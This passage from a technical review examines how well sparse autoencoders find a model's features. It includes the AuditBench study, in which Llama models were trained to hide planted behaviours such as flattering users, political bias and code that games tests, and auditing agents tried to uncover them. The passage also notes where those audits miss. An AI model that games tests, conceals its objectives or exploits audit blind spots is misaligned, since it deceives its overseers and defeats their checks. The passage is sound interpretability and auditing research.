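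Explained variance does not show this because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity in this setup. It also does not distinguish TopK from SAEs that recovered about a fifth as many features.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. In the other set-up, every feature was present in one activation in 160. Going by the frequency curve from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary of this size should cover almost all features that common. TopK did recover 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A dictionary can therefore miss common concepts that another dictionary of the same size finds in the same data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves fewer alternative ways to rebuild the activation.

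### SynthSAEBench

Random directions overlap a great deal in only 100 dimensions. By a rough calculation, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with its nearest neighbour. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer an easier and more realistic benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a typical nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Most of the benchmark's features form trees, in which a narrow feature can occur only with its parent, and many are correlated.

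The recommended SAE size is 4,096 latents, on the assumption that SAEs for real models also have fewer latents than the model has features. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The gap between SAEs and probes therefore appears even when every labelled concept is a true feature with its own direction. This weakens the defence that SAEs lose only because testers pick concepts the model doesn't represent.

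The F1 score of 0.88 is a poor measure of coverage. It is an average over latents, each scored on the feature it matches best, so features with no latent don't lower it. If each latent represents at most one feature, at least three-quarters of the features have no latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka's latents better than those of BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking when they ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.644 for TopK and 0.309 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four SAE types. The two teams used different training settings and somewhat different measures, so recovery rates such as 7–9% may depend on those choices as well as on the SAE type.

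Neither benchmark gives a recovery rate for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real models may contain phenomena nobody has thought to simulate. They treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a real model.

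### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, nobody has a list of true features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues instead asked whether standard tests could tell a fully trained SAE from one in which they had made part of the dictionary random. They trained three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B:

- fixed random directions, so that only the encoder could learn
- directions that started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points
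- a fixed random encoder, so that only the firing thresholds and the decoder could learn

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs. The probe columns show accuracy, and random guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering its other facts.

| Version | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing |
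|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions of latents kept near random directions also scored almost as well as those for the fully trained SAE, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.90.

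Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the restricted versions in 21 of 30 single-latent probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the two match. The restricted directions can also learn more than the phrase "near random" suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. But a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31, lowered the single-latent probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

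These results weaken predictions from both good and bad scores on known concepts. A good score is poor evidence that a dictionary contains the model's features, since one with random directions scores almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A low score is also weak evidence that a dictionary is bad at discovery. If randomizing the directions lowers the score on a single-latent probe by only three points, two dictionaries could differ greatly in what they reveal and still get similar scores.

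On Gemma-2-2B, the restricted TopK SAEs also came close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over to real activations. But they had just argued that these tests can't show whether an SAE has learned real features, so the conclusion doesn't follow, and TopK may still recover more of those features.

Even dictionaries with fixed random directions might be useful for discovery, because the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test this.

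### A fish missing from the training data

With real data, an experimenter can still control which concepts appear in an SAE's training data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports such an experiment on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The SAEs trained on activations that an image model, DINOv3, produced for every class except the tench, a freshwater fish. The image model stayed the same, so any loss of the tench concept came from the SAE's training data.

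A single TopK latent detected tench with an F1 score of 0.98 when the training data included tench, but the best combination of latents scored 0.80 when the data didn't. For ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The ReLU combination had a precision of 0.94 but missed 39% of the tench photographs. Detection of the other nine classes hardly changed.

An SAE can preserve much of a concept that was absent from its training data, spread over latents it learned from other data. But the experimenters used labelled photographs of tench to choose the latents. Someone searching without labels would have about 75 million pairs to choose from in a dictionary of 12,288 latents, one of the sizes in the study. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes for a linear classifier to separate, so the result is probably close to a best case.

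Another experiment in the same study comes closer to a blind search. For pairs of latents in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a language model wrote a short rule describing the words on which both fired. A rule fitted well for 31% of the pairs. In one case, a latent for forms of "add" and another for sorting verbs both fired on "add", "insert" and "delete". Other pairs had no evident meaning, even when the two latents fired together 18 times as often as expected. Combining latents can therefore suggest new candidate concepts, but the study didn't test whether any of them matched a deliberately hidden concept.

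### Language models with planted behaviours

In its 2025 hidden-objective audit, Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this, then asked teams of people who hadn't been told the objective to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. It also doesn't measure how much SAEs contributed. Such audits are hard to scale up because people who have learned the answer can't repeat the search.

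Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent. They gave each copy of the open model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it, which produced 56 models. One planting method used 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour, and the other used 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it.

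The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. At the end it gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a second language model counted the search as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the search 16 times for each model and tool.

For the SAE tool, they used a public SAE for the original Llama model:

1. They ran the altered model on 50 fixed questions and listed the 50 most active latents at each token.
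2. They removed latents whose descriptions concerned grammar or other low-level properties.
3. They removed tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme, and gave the agent the rest.

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of searches. The SAE tool helped little on any of the four groups of models. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote many text openings for the altered model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

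The SAE tool did help with one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 searches with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. Latents about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers showed the bias. This is a discovery, but Sheshadri and colleagues selected it as a case where a tool made a difference. The model was also one of 12 they had used to tune the tools, including the filter for common themes. Three other tools found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 searches.

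For the model that cheats on coding tests, the tool showed the agent relevant latents from the dictionary, which represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A low discovery rate can therefore be due to the agent as well as the dictionary.

The choice of text can also cause a miss. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. None of the tools that read the model's internal activity helped to find it. The SAE tool always used the same 50 questions, so latents connected with Anthropic staff may never have fired. A tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 searches on two of the models. Some of these messages claimed to come from Anthropic employees, which gave the agent the clue it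 needed. AuditBench therefore tests one particular way of using SAEs, and an agent that could choose its own text might do better.

### How to read a search that finds nothing

A discovery rate makes it possible to calculate how much an unsuccessful search should change an investigator's mind. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a hidden behaviour before the search and $s$ the share of such behaviours that the search finds. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

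$$P(\text{hidden behaviour} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}.$$

The table starts from a probability of 20%.

| Share of hidden behaviours the search finds | Probability that one remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 96% | 1% |

Even a search that finds most planted behaviours leaves a substantial risk of missing a real one. If a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden behaviour before the search, finding nothing would lower that to 1% only if the search finds 96% of planted behaviours.

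How much an unsuccessful search should reassure an investigator also depends on which planted behaviours resemble the one they fear. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. If the investigator initially thought there was a 20% chance that the behaviour was present, an unsuccessful search would lower that to 11% at the first success rate and 16% at the second.

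Repeating the search may not help. Suppose that it finds 30% of planted behaviours on average. If each behaviour has a 30% chance of turning up in each search, 16 unsuccessful searches reduce the probability that a behaviour is present from 20% to less than 0.1%. But if the search always finds the same 30% of behaviours and never finds the rest, the first unsuccessful search reduces the probability to 15% and repeating it has no further effect. AuditBench's results partly fit this second case. With chat alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 searches, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64.

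For the same reason, an SAE search adds to an earlier search only if it can find behaviours that the earlier one missed. Suppose that chat finds 35% of behaviours, and that a chat search that finds nothing leaves a 14% chance that a behaviour is present. If the SAE would find 5% of the behaviours that chat misses, a second unsuccessful search lowers that chance only to 13.4%.

The formula assumes that the search can end without naming a behaviour, but the agents in AuditBench always gave ten guesses and weren't penalised for wrong ones. An investigator would have to test each guess on the model, much as researchers relabel headlines, and report finding nothing only if every guess failed. Some wrong guesses may still pass the test. If this happened in a fifth of models with no hidden behaviour, and the search found 60% of real ones, the chance of a hidden behaviour after finding nothing would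 be 11%, compared with 9% without false alarms. A positive result would be right only 43% of the time.

### Planted and natural behaviours

The discovery rate for planted behaviours may overestimate how often natural ones would be found. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant behaviours changes only a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that emerged gradually in ordinary training might be spread more widely.

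Planted behaviours are also easy to put into words, because someone had to describe them before planting. Models trained on documents about their behaviour were easier to investigate than models trained on demonstrations. A natural behaviour may have no description in the training text, and a searcher may not have a name for it. Half of the demonstration conversations showed the planted behaviour, whereas a natural fault might appear in one conversation in a million.

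The agents in AuditBench also knew what kind of thing to look for. Every model they investigated had a hidden behaviour, so they never had to decide whether one existed.

Other differences make planted behaviours harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit their behaviour, whereas a model with an accidental fault might readily admit it. The SAE was trained on the original Llama model, before any behaviour was planted, so it could help only if existing latents, such as those for AI governance, happened to fit. An SAE trained on the altered model might do better. Nobody knows whether all the differences together make planted behaviours easier or harder to find, so the 58% and 35% rates apply to AuditBench's behaviours and may not hold for hidden behaviours in general.

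### Comparing labelled scores with discovery rates

None of these experiments shows whether dictionaries that do well on labelled concepts also do well at discovery. That would require measuring both on the same dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) does part of this with artificial data.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five types at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that they would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and could not learn the other 12,288. The table shows the rank correlation between an SAE's score on labelled tasks and how closely its latents' directions matched true features.

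| Labelled task | One latent | Four latents | Sixteen latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frequent feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of frequent features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| One rarer feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| A combination of rarer features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

Labelled tasks on frequent features were a fairly good guide to how well a dictionary had recovered true features. But dictionaries with better latents did no better on the rarer features, and slightly worse on combinations of them. With 35 dictionaries, correlations between about −0.33 and 0.33 could easily arise by chance, so only one of the six correlations for rarer features is clearly different from zero. The labelled tasks were a weaker guide to a second measure of quality, whether latents fire at the right times, even for frequent features.

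This suggests that a good score on common concepts might not predict success with rare ones. But Chanin included the rarer features as a check and expected no correlation. Also, nobody searched the dictionaries without knowing the answers. A full test on a language model could work as follows.

1. Describe the concepts that investigators fear missing. Estimate how often they would occur in the SAE's training text, and note whether a single word expresses them or they take different forms in different contexts.
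2. Plant about 50 concepts that match this description. Alternatively, take concepts the model already represents and remove examples from the SAE's training text until they are rare enough. Include some models with nothing planted, so that searchers can be wrong when they report a discovery.
3. Train at least ten dictionaries that differ widely in type, width and L0, and add one with fixed random directions. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, most standard tests couldn't distinguish them reliably.
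4. Score every dictionary on labelled tasks. The 113 classification tasks are a sensible choice, because repeated runs on one SAE gave scores that varied by only 0.001–0.002. Some other tests are unsuitable. One that measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading correlation ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones.
5. Give the dictionaries to searchers who don't know what is planted, with equal time for each, and have another group search without a dictionary. For each planted concept, record separately whether the dictionary has a latent for it, whether the searcher saw that latent, and whether the searcher named the concept.
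6. Calculate the discovery rate for each dictionary and report its correlation with the labelled score, along with the uncertainty.

The numbers of dictionaries and planted concepts both limit what such a test can show. With ten dictionaries, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance. With 50 planted concepts, a discovery rate near 50% has a typical error of about 7 percentage points. If the true rates differ between dictionaries by about 10 points, that error alone would reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to about 0.65. Testers should also report the correlation separately for common and rare planted concepts, because Chanin's results differed so much between the two.
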